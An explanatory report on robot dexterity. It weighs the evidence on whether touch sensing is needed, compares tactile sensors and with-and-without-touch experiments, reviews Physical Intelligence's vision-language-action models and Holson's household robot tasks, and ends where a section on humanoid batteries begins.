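A hand that is strong and durable enough for a job can still fail because it cannot detect what happens where it touches the object. Brooks considers this the main reason today's humanoids will not become dexterous. Recent experiments suggest that the need for touch depends on the task. In one set of tests, touch sensors made no difference when a robot placed a rigid block, but nearly quadrupled its success rate at pulling a marker out of an opaque bag.

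### What human fingertips detect

Brooks, citing a review of work by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, says the hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. These receptors are of four types.

| Receptor | Under steady pressure | Area of skin covered | What it signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel cell complex | Keeps firing | Small | Gentle pressure, edges and shape |
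| Meissner corpuscle | Soon stops | Small | Faint vibrations when an object begins to slip |
| Pacinian corpuscle | Soon stops | Large | Fast vibrations, including those that travel through a tool |
| Ruffini ending | Keeps firing | Large | Stretching of the skin |

In the 1980s Johansson and Göran Westling had people lift small objects whose surfaces varied in slipperiness. People squeezed only a little harder than necessary, and harder on slippery surfaces. When an object began to slip, they automatically tightened their grip about 70 milliseconds later. If the grip is 10% too weak, an object slides only about 2.4 mm in that time. When their fingers were numbed, people largely lost the ability to adjust their grip to the surface.

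Two videos from Johansson's laboratory show how numbing the fingertips affects an everyday task. With normal touch, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops matches, fails to pick one up from the table and struggles to turn a match the right way round. She eventually lights one, but takes about four times as long. The videos show only one person, and she had learned to handle matches with a sense of touch, so they don't show how well someone who had never relied on touch would do.

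### Brooks's argument about touch data

Brooks published his argument in September 2025. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Neural networks mastered speech, images and language with the help of front ends that engineers had designed to prepare the data.
2. Those front ends grew out of long experience of recording sound, pictures and text and replaying them to people. Touch has no such tradition.
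3. Video of people at work shows how their hands move but leaves out the forces.
4. Training robots on such video, as Figure and Tesla planned to do, will therefore not make them dexterous.

The first premise is right about the history. Speech recognisers, for example, usually receive sound that engineers have cut into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands. But networks can learn more of this processing themselves than Brooks suggests. Some later speech models learn from the raw sound wave, and many vision models no longer use the built-in image filters he describes. Touch may not need a front end of its own either. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) turned touch readings into grey images and fed them to a network pretrained on photographs, and touch still raised success rates.

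Poor processing can still make a touch sensor's data useless. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot to turn a container on a table using a camera-based touch sensor. The robot succeeded in 70% of trials when a standard image network processed the sensor's pictures, and in none when a simpler statistical method compressed them.

The second premise was more justified in 2025 than it is now. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a glove that records fingertip pressure and 22 joint angles while a person works. Pei reports that policies trained this way succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 29% for the best alternative, and were still improving at 1,000 demonstrations per task. The largest touch-based policy in Pei's survey, FTP-1, learned from about 3,000 hours of data, still far less than the hundreds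 of thousands of hours that companies say they have collected with other wearable devices.

The third premise holds best for rigid objects. A hand that grips a steel mug with 5 N looks the same on video as one that grips it with 15 N. Soft objects deform, so video shows more about the force on them. *ExoBridge* (2026) also cites two methods that estimate a hand's pressure from ordinary images or video. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) used a policy with touch to train one that had only cameras. The camera-only policy succeeded in 72.5% of real trials, compared with 50% for one trained on vision alone. The camera images contained information about contact that training could extract only with the help of touch data.

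Robots can also estimate force from motor current. Pei describes a tendon-driven hand that estimates forces to within 0.2 N from its own joints and motors. These estimates help a robot control its grip, but they can't supply the forces missing from a video of a person.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow for every task. The woman with numb fingertips still lit the match, and surgeons stitched for years through da Vinci robots with little or no force feedback. When a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who holds down a job, Brooks replied that she could not do everything manual work requires, such as finding the right object in a pocket she can't see into. He told another reader that current approaches won't learn the tasks at all, and that he was not arguing about speed. The match videos are weak evidence for that claim because they show only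 a slowdown. The pocket is a better example because no outside camera can see what is inside.

A robot could also learn movements from video and learn forces from its own practice. Brooks's argument is therefore strongest against training on video alone. He told a third reader that he was not ruling out other kinds of sensor.

### How touch sensors work

Resistive sensors contain a material whose electrical resistance changes when something presses on it. They are thin and cheap, but their readings drift and most measure only how hard an object presses, not how hard it pulls sideways.

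Capacitive sensors have two conductors with a soft layer between them. Capacitance is inversely proportional to the gap, so squeezing the layer by 10% raises the capacitance by 11%. These sensors respond to very light touches, but moisture and nearby metal can disturb their readings.

In magnetic sensors, a soft skin holds small magnets, and chips underneath measure how the magnetic field changes as the skin deforms. These sensors can measure sideways force as well as pressure. The skin contains no electronics, so a user can replace it cheaply when it wears out. Magnets and steel tools can cause false readings.

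Camera-based sensors, such as GelSight, have a small camera behind a soft gel with a reflective coating. Lights of different colours shine across the gel from different sides, so the colour at each point shows which way the surface slopes. Dots on the gel move when an object pulls the gel sideways. These sensors give the finest detail, but they take up the most room and their gel wears.

Zorin and colleagues compared six sensors, none of them capacitive.

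| Sensor | Type | Sensing points | Readings per second | Time to reach 90% of full reading | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force-sensing resistor | Resistive | 1 | Depends on the electronics | 0.02 s | $5 |
| FlexiTac | Resistive | 384 | 20–100 | 0.17 s | $35 |
| Liquid-metal pad | Resistive | 6 | Depends on the electronics | 1.13 s | $5 |
| eFlesh | Magnetic | 5 | 100 | 0.03 s | $35 |
| Daimon | Camera-based | 320 × 240 image | 60 or 120 | 0.13 s | $965 |
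| Contact microphone | Vibration | 1 | 44,100 | 0.04 s | $27 |

Five Daimon fingertips would cost $4,825, about three-quarters of the price of Unitree's complete Dex5-S hand. The $5 resistor gave the most consistent readings over an hour of repeated pressing, while FlexiTac's reading at rest drifted. An hour is too short to measure wear, so a buyer would also need to know how many grasps the skin lasts and the price of a replacement.

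### Why data from one sensor rarely suits another

Most cameras produce the same kind of data, a grid of brightness values, so a network trained on one camera's pictures usually works on another's. Touch sensors have no common format. The same press produces a picture from a Daimon, 384 pressure values from a FlexiTac and a few force directions from an eFlesh.

Converting the readings to a common scale doesn't solve the problem. Zorin and colleagues scaled each sensor's output from 0 to 1 and pressed on it with differently shaped tips. A Daimon averaged more than 0.5 under a flat tip but about 0.25 under a round one. In one test, a FlexiTac averaged 0.47 with nothing touching it. A policy that treated any reading above 0.3 as contact would miss the round tip on the Daimon and detect an object that wasn't there on the FlexiTac.

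Even two copies of the same sensor can give different readings. Yang and colleagues found that the resting readings of their FlexiTac pads changed when they replaced a pad. Pei describes several partial remedies, such as giving each type of sensor its own input network in front of a shared model. In one study, people wearing touch-sensing gloves taught a robot tasks such as screwing in a light bulb. Average success across the tasks dropped to 28% when the researchers left out the step that matched the glove's signals to the robot's.

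DEXOP, a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, avoids the conversion by recording touch through a robot hand while a person moves it. The person wears an exoskeleton without motors, whose linkages move the fingers of the robot hand, about 10 cm from the person's own hand. When a robot finger meets an object, the linkage also stops the person's finger, so the person feels the resistance in the joints. Sensors on the robot hand record the contact in the same form that a robot with that hand would later receive.

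Brooks praises what appears to be the same device as a step towards the right data, but notes that it doesn't record the forces in the person's arm. The wearer's skin also doesn't touch the object, so the wearer may miss a slip that a bare fingertip would detect. *DEXO* (Alvarez, 2025) describes what appears to be a forerunner of the device, used to train a robot with the same joints as the exoskeleton. A company that changes its robot's hand may therefore have to build a new device and record much of its data again.

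### Comparisons with and without touch

In the clearest recent test, Yang and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,000 trials with a two-jaw gripper. They trained policies on the same demonstrations with and without the signals from two FlexiTac pads. For three tasks, they also tested the robot with and without its wrist camera. The robot always had two other camera views.

| Task | Wrist camera | Success without touch | Success with touch | Trials each |
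|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a rigid block | Yes | 60% | 60% | 25 |
| Placing a sponge without squashing it | Yes | 76% | 88% | 25 |
| Putting a straw through a lid | Yes | 43% | 65% | 60 |
| Taking a marker from an opaque bag | No | 22% | 82% | 60 |
| | Yes | 50% | 72% | 60 |
| Inserting a plug | No | 15% | 47% | 60 |
| | Yes | 33% | 50% | 60 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | No | 22% | 72% | 60 |
| | Yes | 47% | 65% | 60 |

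Touch helped most when the robot had no wrist camera, so the two sensors probably supply some of the same information. In all three tasks, the robot did better with touch and no wrist camera than with a wrist camera and no touch, although the difference in the plug task was not statistically significant. The team trained each policy only once, so chance differences in training may explain part of the gaps.

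*Visuo-Tactile Object Pose Estimation for a Multi-Finger Robot Hand* (2025) also found that touch mattered most when the camera's view was poor. Touch made estimates of an object's position more accurate only after the hand had turned and hidden the object.

*ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no overall benefit from adding touch. It compared two vision-only policies with two related policies that also used GelSight touch sensors, testing each policy 30 times on each of four tasks. The vision-only policies succeeded in 107 of 240 trials and the touch policies in 83. The largest drop was in tightening a screw with an Allen key, where one vision-only policy succeeded in 17 of 30 trials and its touch counterpart in 3.

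Xiang and colleagues suggest three reasons. The sensors covered only the inner fingertips, so they missed collisions with the back of the finger. The human demonstrators had used the plug to feel for the socket's holes, but the policies didn't learn to do this. The touch policies responded to the wrong signals, and often stopped turning the Allen key when it slipped in the gripper, even though the screw was still loose. The touch policies also had a different structure or different pretraining, so the comparison is weaker evidence about touch itself than Yang and colleagues' test.

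One of the touch policies did better than the others when the task changed. All four policies had learned to open a door by turning its knob 60°. On doors that looked the same but needed 72° or 80°, three policies kept turning the knob about as far as before and almost never opened the 80° door. The fourth, Reactive Diffusion Policy, turned it further and opened the 72° door in 80% of trials and the 80° door in 53%. It has a fast component that responds to touch between the slower decisions of the main policy.

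Many policies can't respond that quickly. In Zorin and colleagues' tests, the robot carried out 32 steps at 20 steps a second before the policy chose new ones, so up to 1.6 seconds could pass before a new touch reading changed its plan. A person tightens a slipping grip in less than 0.08 seconds. Such a policy can use touch to judge whether a can is full, but it responds too slowly to catch the can as it slips.

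Zorin and colleagues' results also varied with the sensor. When the robot had to move cans of unknown weight, a contact microphone raised success from 65% to 90%, but the camera-based sensor lowered it from 95% to 80%, in 20 trials each. When the robot had to insert a plug, the microphone raised success from 2 in 10 trials to 7 in 10. If touch made no difference, a gap that large would still occur in about 1 in 14 comparisons.

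Some of a touch sensor's benefit may come from the grip of its surface. Policies that did not use touch data moved the cans successfully in 81% of trials with high-friction pads and 62.5% with slippery ones. A company that compares a bare metal finger with a rubber-covered sensor may therefore attribute to touch sensing an improvement that came from the rubber.

The way a policy uses touch can matter as much as whether it has touch. In *OpenViTac* (2026), the best touch policy beat a leading vision-only policy, π0.5, by 13.5 percentage points in real-world tests. FTP-1 scored almost as well, although it was one of the touch policies that gave no benefit in Xiang and colleagues' tests. In *SimpleTouch* (2026), two touch policies succeeded in 71.3% and 62.5% of trials on the same four tasks.

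There is less evidence for hands with several fingers. Pei reports that fingertip sensors raised success by 25% on average in MILE, which pairs a four-fingered hand with a matching exoskeleton. The benefit depended heavily on the task and the learning method. With one method, touch raised the number of successful egg pinches in 30 trials from 6 to 23, but successful cube turns only from 7 to 9. With another method, egg pinches rose only from 6 to 8.

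### How many sensors a hand needs

Covering a whole hand in sensors may bring little benefit over using fewer. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Optimization of Tactile Sensor Configurations for Efficient Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated Shadow Hand to turn a block, first with 92 sensors and then with fewer. It kept 93% of its original performance with 21 sensors, about 90% with 14, and 67% with none. If the full set gave a 40% success rate, which is within the range they report, 21 sensors would give about 37% and none about 27%.

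The most useful sensors were on the thumb, ring finger and little finger, while those on the middle finger seemed to make learning harder. But the results were noisy, so differences of a few points between layouts may mean little. Removing 30 sensors from the back of the hand, which almost never touched the block, cut performance to about 86%, and removing another 41 raised it to 93%. The simulated sensors registered only whether something touched them, so the study can't show how many sensors a real hand needs to measure force or detect slip. *The Role of Touch* (2025), another simulation of the same hand, found that the most useful places for sensors changed with the object's size and shape.

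### Touch in commercial robots

Amazon's Vulcan robot shows that touch can be useful without a humanlike hand. Amazon introduced it in 2025 to store and pick products in crowded fabric compartments. To store an item, the robot pushes the other products aside with a flat blade, and two paddles with moving belts feed the new item into the gap. Force sensors detect when the tool touches something and measure how hard it pushes, so the robot can make room without crushing anything. A second arm picks items with a suction cup and a camera. Amazon said at the launch that Vulcan could handle about three-quarters of the types of item the company stocked, at speeds comparable to its workers'.

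Figure and Tesla, the two companies Brooks criticised for relying on video, now also fit touch sensors to their robots. Pei, drawing on company or press reports, lists fingertip sensors on Figure 03 that respond to about 3 g of force (0.03 N) and fingertip touch sensing on Tesla's Optimus V3. The robots may still learn most movements from video, but the companies evidently don't expect cameras to be enough for handling objects.

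### Deciding which kind of touch a task needs

An engineer can start by recording the task through the robot's own cameras and asking someone to mark when the object makes contact, slips or reaches its final position. If the person can do this reliably, the cameras already supply the information and the policy needs improving first. If not, moving a camera or adding one to the wrist may be enough, and touch sensing is worth considering for whatever the cameras still miss.

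| Signal | When the task needs it | Sensor to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The next movement depends on whether something has touched, as when a plug meets a socket | Motor current or a force-sensing resistor |
| Force | Too little force drops the object and too much damages it | Motor current in a low-friction joint, or a fingertip force sensor |
| Slip | Weight or friction varies too much for one safe grip force | A magnetic sensor or contact microphone |
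| Texture | The robot must tell surfaces apart where it can't see them | A contact microphone or camera-based sensor |

Whether a robot needs to sense force or only contact depends on how much error the task tolerates. A 100 g pastry with a friction coefficient of 0.5 slips if two fingers each press with less than about 1 N. If more than 3 N would crush it, the robot should aim for 2 N and stay within 1 N of that. The highly geared finger in the earlier kitchen-scale example could be off by 4 N, so it would need a fingertip force sensor, while a joint that can estimate force to within 0.2 N would be accurate enough without one.

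Detecting slip matters when friction or weight is unpredictable. To hold a 500 g bottle, each of two fingers must press with about 5 N if the bottle is dry (friction coefficient 0.5) and about 12 N if it is wet (0.2). If the bottle can withstand 20 N, the robot can grip it with 15 N either way and doesn't need slip detection. If the bottle dents at 8 N, the robot has to start gently and tighten when it slips, or recognise that it is wet and support it from below. A fast slip sensor helps only if the controller also reacts quickly.

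Few jobs require a robot to sense texture, but sorting fabrics inside a bag might. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Researchers Give Robots a Delicate Touch* describes a fingertip that combines a force gauge with a microphone behind a plastic fingernail. The fingertip can distinguish materials by their vibrations, detect slip and count stacked paper cups by sliding the nail along their edges. It costs less than $100, so trying several signals at once doesn't have to be expensive.

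Before buying sensors for a whole fleet, the engineer should compare policies with and without the touch signal, as in the earlier sensor test. If touch raises the success rate from 50% to 70%, the engineer needs about 90 trials of each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A test with 10 trials of each, the number Zorin and colleagues ran for the plug, would usually miss an improvement of that size.

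## What better software achieves on unchanged hardware

Some of the most skilful robots of 2025 and 2026 had cameras, two arms and parallel-jaw grippers, but no touch sensors. They improved mainly because their policies did. The longest series of results comes from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds models to control many kinds of robot. Its experiments in effect tested successive policies on similar hardware.

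### How the models learn

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its training starts from a model that has already learned from pictures and text, so it can recognise a teapot before it controls a robot. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. An "action expert" with 860 million of these parameters produces the movements. It plans 50 steps at a time, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps before it switches to a new plan.

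People do the same task in different ways, and a network that learned their average movement might reach between two good grasps. The action expert avoids this by learning to remove noise. In the version that *π*0.6* (2025) describes, the training program blends the correct action a with random noise ω:

blend = η × a + (1 − η) × ω, with η between 0 and 1.

The network receives the blend and learns to predict ω − a. If the correct joint angle is 20°, the noise is 60° and η is 0.5, the blend is 40° and the correct prediction is 60° − 20°, which is also 40°. Subtracting half of that prediction, 20°, from the blend recovers the correct angle. On the robot, the action expert starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps.

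A policy that only copies demonstrations also copies the operator's slowness and mistakes. Physical Intelligence therefore lets the robot practise. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 3,000 steps at one moment and 2,900 steps 50 steps later, the robot is 50 steps ahead of the prediction. The training program labels actions that get far enough ahead as "positive" and the rest as "negative". The policy learns from both, and the robot then runs with an instruction to take "positive" actions. An operator can also take over during an attempt, and the program always labels those corrections "positive".

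### What practice added

*π*0.6* tested this method on two fixed arms with six joints each, parallel-jaw grippers and three cameras. The robot had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or shorts, 500 seconds for a button-up shirt, 200 seconds to make a double espresso on a commercial machine, and 600 seconds to assemble and stack a cardboard box. Practice more than doubled the number of button-up shirts the robot folded and espressos it made per hour, and cut its failures on both tasks by more than half.

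Much of that gain probably came from speed. If failures fell from 20% to 10%, the success rate would rise from 80% to 90%, a factor of only 1.13, so the robot would also have to work almost 1.8 times as fast to double its output. Halving the failures would double output on its own only if the robot had been failing two-thirds of the time. So the arms could probably move faster than the earlier policy moved them.

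A later method concentrates the practice on the hardest moment of a task. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) applied it to driving a 3 mm screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The screwdriver's tip is about 10 cm from the gripper, so a tilt of half a degree moves the tip by 0.9 mm, enough to miss the screw. Because retraining the whole VLA on the robot would be slow, the method trains a small network to adjust the VLA's movements. The network receives the VLA's proposed movement and a summary of its observations.

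For the Ethernet cable, the small network needed 15 minutes of robot data, collected over two hours.

| Control | Median steps to insert the cable | Time at 50 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| VLA before practice | 228 | 4.6 s |
| Person using teleoperation | 146 | 2.9 s |
| VLA after practice | 66 | 1.3 s |

After practice, half of the robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration in the data. These times cover only the insertion, but they show that an arm can be faster than a successful teleoperation test suggests. An engineer who saw an operator take three seconds might have blamed the motors for a delay that software could cut by more than half.

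Physical Intelligence says that the contact between screw and screwdriver is hard to see even in the wrist camera's image, yet practice made the robot faster and more successful. In the Toyota Research Institute's tests, touch sensing made policies more successful at inserting a plug, but those policies had learned only by copying demonstrations. Repeating the comparison with policies that have also practiced would show how much touch sensing still helps.

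### From separate skills to one model

The table lists the main steps. The tasks changed from one release to the next, so the results do not form a single curve.

| Date | Software | What the robots did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | π0 | Unloaded a dryer and folded the laundry | One uncut, autonomous video |
| April 2025 | π0.5 | Cleaned unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms | About 80% success in unfamiliar homes |
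| November 2025 | π0.6 with practice | Folded shirts, made espresso, built boxes | Output more than doubled on the hardest tasks |
| December 2025 | π0.6 with new demonstrations | Household tasks chosen by an outsider | 52% average success |
| March 2026 | π0.6 with practice on the last millimetre | Drove screws and inserted plugs | Faster than teleoperation on one task |
| April 2026 | π0.7 | Familiar and new tasks with one model | Often over 90% on familiar tasks, 60–80% on new ones |

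The π0.5 figure comes from rayansmalik, in *Startups to Join*, who adds that only 2.4% of the training data came from mobile robots working in homes. The rest came from different robots and places, and it evidently helped.

π0.7, a single model, matched the separate policies trained through practice on laundry, espresso and box tasks, and it finished button-up shirts and boxes faster. Its training data contained those policies' attempts, including failed ones. Ai and colleagues labelled the data with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that at run time they could prompt the model for fast, top-quality work. The model kept improving as the labelled data grew, but without the labels, adding lower-quality laundry data could make it worse.

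The robot still needed help with new tasks. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), it got only partway when told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those instructions to train a second model that gives them automatically, and the robot could do the job without a person's help or new teleoperated demonstrations.

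Robots running π0.6 have also begun paid work. At a laundry, one worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The remaining 8% would amount to about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. In a warehouse, a robot running the same model packed 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers adapt its latest models to their own robots.

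### Holson's household Olympics

In September 2025 Benjie Holson set robots 15 everyday tasks that he had chosen to be too hard for the methods of the time, and demonstrated each one himself. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* lists four weaknesses of robots that learn from demonstrations: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and accuracy of only 1–3 cm. Holson attributes the limited accuracy more to teleoperation than to the models.

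A winning robot had to work autonomously in an uncut video at normal speed, but could take up to ten times as long as Holson. Because one success was enough, the rules tested only whether existing machines could do a task at all.

Physical Intelligence published its attempt three months later. In the table, "PI" marks the tasks it completed.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics, 18 s | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: PI |
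| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: PI | Turn a sock inside out: PI | Hang a dress shirt: gripper too wide |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: PI | Make a peanut butter sandwich: PI | Use a key: PI |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: PI | Peel an orange: PI, but only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: PI | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: PI | Wash a greasy pan: PI |

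Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks, but that total includes the orange task. The company's own *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) excludes it because the robot used a tool, which the rules banned for that task.

The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and completed 72% of the steps. A robot with a 52% chance of success has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, which is enough to make a video. To reach the 99.7% success rate of a factory line, its failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 160. The company published no rates for individual tasks, so some may be far below the average. It also says it did not do everything it could to raise the success rates, such as adding practice.

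Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new demonstrations. The company also trained a comparison policy from an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training. That policy completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average. Earlier training on robot data therefore raised the success rate from 0% to 52%.

Holson had expected spreading peanut butter and wiping glass to need force feedback, and keys and socks to need hands with many fingers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage that *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints. He told Scientific American that the robots had no force sensors. A wrist camera records how the gripper's rubber and the object deform, such as when bread squashes under the knife, and the policy learns what this deformation implies about the force.

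The key task shows how two simple grippers can replace some in-hand manipulation. The robot picked the key up from a table and used both grippers to turn it to the right angle without putting it down. Nobody has claimed success at the harder version, in which the key drops into one hand and that hand must do everything. The company also did not report how stiff its lock was, so the result does not show whether the robot could handle a lock that needs 50 N at the fingertips.

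The gripper itself was the obstacle in two gold tasks. It was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a tool. The company said it should make the next version narrower. Holson had estimated that the shirt task was 3–10 years away, partly because a strong, dexterous hand small enough for a sleeve would be hard to build.

### Later attempts

In April 2026 the Chinese company Robotera took on three of the tasks, and GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that its robot had peeled an orange without tools. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the times:

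| Task | Physical Intelligence | Robotera |
|---|---|---|
| Peel an orange | 2 min 46 s, with a tool | 1 min 47 s, without one |
| Use a key | 66 s | 49 s |
| Turn a sock inside out | 176 demonstrations | 64 s, with 120 demonstrations |

Peeling the orange was therefore impossible with Physical Intelligence's gripper, but not for robots in general. Machine Heart credits Robotera's software for the win, yet better software alone could not have overcome that gripper's limits. Machine Heart gives no success rates, so Robotera's robot may have been faster without being more reliable.

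Figure's Helix 02 model controlled a humanoid's whole body through a four-minute autonomous task with 61 actions, using palm cameras and touch sensors. Because Figure changed the hardware and software together, it is harder to tell how much each contributed.

Holson has since set a second round of 15 tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, several of which need speed or strength. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood and putting a cover on a duvet. An egg tossed from 0.9 m at 3 m/s arrives in 0.3 seconds. A robot that updates its plan every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, as π0.7 does, could still be following a plan made before the throw when the egg arrives. Faster control might solve that if the arm can also move fast enough to reach the egg.

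At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, robots broke sprint records but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games*, by MANUS, reports that a robot hand controlled by a person wearing the company's glove won events in nail fixing, cable connection and bottle opening. Winning shows only that the other entrants did worse, but the hand could do some version of these jobs. If an autonomous robot with the same hand failed at them, it would probably need a better policy.

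### How hardware decides what software can learn

A robot's hardware affects its training well before strength becomes a limit. In 2008, Holson worked on a robot with a 22-DoF hand on one arm and a two-finger gripper on the other. The hand was so hard to control that he used the gripper for most teleoperated tasks. A team that trained a robot on recordings of this teleoperation would have plenty of data for the gripper and little for the hand, and might conclude that robots learn better with grippers.

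Heavy arms cause a similar problem. The inertia of the two industrial arms on Physical Intelligence's UR5e robot makes them difficult to teleoperate precisely. Ai and colleagues had recorded laundry folding only on smaller, lighter arms, but π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e in 80% of trials. People using the light arms often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suited the larger arms better.

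Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, each attempted the same task three times on the UR5e and succeeded about 81% of the time. They had never folded a shirt with those arms and got no practice, so they would probably have improved, as the operators in the Mobile ALOHA study did. Even so, a company may be able to collect data on cheap arms that are easy to control and use it on stronger arms that are harder to control.

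How well skills transfer from people to robots depends on how closely the two match. Pei describes a comparison in the Liber-0 study in which 10,000 hours of recordings from people wearing gloves trained a robot better than 2 million hours of web video, with identical later training on robot data. An hour of glove data was therefore worth more than 200 hours of video, at least for that robot and those tasks. At a wage of $30 an hour, recording 10,000 hours would cost $300,000, which many companies could afford.

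The same study also found that a more humanlike robot gained more from the same human data, which is the argument for buying a humanlike hand even where a gripper could do the job. The advantage is smaller if the hand breaks often, as Dactyl's did, or if a model such as π0.7 already makes the gripper good enough.

EgoScale, another study in Pei's survey, measured what more human data buys. It found that the model's error on data held back from training fell in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours:

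error = A − B × log(hours), where A and B are constants.

Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 hours reduces the error as much as increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000, although the second step takes ten times as many new recordings. The formula cannot hold for unlimited amounts of data, because it would eventually give an error below zero. Robots trained with more human data also completed more of their tasks. However, the error measures prediction, and better prediction does not make a gripper fit into a sleeve that is too narrow for it.

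More human data can hurt performance if there is too little robot data to go with it. In the DexWild study, a five-to-one ratio of human to robot data worked worse than two-to-one. Pei cites press reports of 270,000 to more than 500,000 hours of wearable recordings at companies developing models such as Generalist's GEN-1.5. Those totals are hard to interpret without knowing how closely the devices match the robots and how much robot data the companies have.

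### Sorting the remaining failures

More data can fix a failure only if the robot is physically able to succeed and its sensors supply enough information.

| Cause of failure | Example | Could more data fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar setting | A different table, lighting or sock | Yes, but possibly at great cost |
| Unfamiliar task | Loading an air fryer | Yes, or spoken coaching |
| Inaccurate last step | Lining up a screwdriver with a screw | Yes, especially practice on the robot |
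| Reach | A gripper too wide for a sleeve | No |
| Force | A fingertip limited to 30 N and a lock that needs 50 N | No, unless another grip needs less force |
| Speed | A joint already at its top speed | No, unless a shorter movement works |
| Heat | A hand that weakens after 40 minutes | Partly, by gripping less tightly |
| Missing sensor | A marker hidden in an opaque bag | Partly, if a camera or motor current carries the same information |

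Holson told Scientific American that each step towards handling more varied situations seems to take about ten times as much data. An engineer can estimate how much data a particular task will need by training the policy on increasing amounts. Suppose the policy fails in 40% of trials after 10 hours of demonstrations, 28% after 20 hours and 20% after 40 hours. Each doubling cuts failures by about 30%. If that continued, reaching a 0.3% failure rate would take almost 12 more doublings, or about 140,000 hours. More demonstrations could fix these failures in principle, but practice on the robot, or a simpler fixture, would almost certainly be cheaper.

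If the failure rate instead levels off at 10%, the engineer should look at what the remaining failures have in common. Records of joint angles, torques, speeds and motor temperatures show whether the robot had reached a limit in each failure. If it hadn't, the cause may be a missing sensor, poor demonstrations or a model that cannot learn the task. Having a person control the robot using only its sensor signals helps to distinguish these causes.

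### How far software can go before hardware stops it

Simple grippers can do more than most roboticists would have guessed in 2024. Holson picked 15 tasks that he thought would require better hardware, and Physical Intelligence completed ten of them within about three months without it. Only two were physically impossible for its gripper. The proportion of impossible tasks might be higher in another set, since Holson's list contains little heavy lifting and no work that lasts all day.

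These results count against the strongest form of Brooks's argument, that current methods cannot learn such tasks at all, but they don't refute his forecast. Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual work just as well and more cheaply within decades. Robots that fail in about half their attempts at a set of household tasks are far from that standard, although their grippers can evidently do most of those tasks.

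Hardware also causes a growing share of failures as policies improve. Suppose a robot fails in 48 of 100 attempts, 44 times because of its policy and 4 times because the gripper slips at its maximum force. Hardware then causes only 8% of the failures, and a better gripper would help little. If better software reduces the policy's failures from 44 to 2, the same gripper causes two-thirds of the remaining failures, and no policy that relies on that grip can raise success above 96%. A 96% success rate may be enough for a household robot that occasionally asks for help, but a factory line that needs 99.7% would have to replace the gripper.

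Practice made the arms faster because they had been moving well below their limits. It will stop helping once the motors reach full speed or torque, as ANYmal's did in its fastest run. Engineers can tell how close a robot is to this point by logging how much of each task it spends at those limits. If it is there 5% of the time, better software can probably still make it much faster. At 80%, most further gains have to come from new actuators or a different way of doing the task.

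## Batteries and working hours

A factory robot arm can run on mains power all day, but a walking humanoid has to carry its energy. *Humanoid Robot Batteries* (Hawkins, 2026) cites the battery maker LG Energy Solution as saying that most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while industrial shifts last 8–12 hours. Whether that gap matters depends on how easily the robot can get more energy.

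### Where the energy goes

A robot's running time is its usable battery energy divided by its average power draw. Usable energy is less than the capacity on the label because the battery's software protects the cells by preventing them from fully charging or discharging. Cold weather reduces usable energy further.

Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* reports that the Figure 03 humanoid has a battery capacity of 2.3 kWh and runs for five hours, so its average power is 2,300 ÷ 5 = 460 W. If the software keeps 10% of the capacity in reserve, the average is 414 W. The company doesn't say what work the robot can do for five hours, so a buyer with a harder job should expect a shorter running time.

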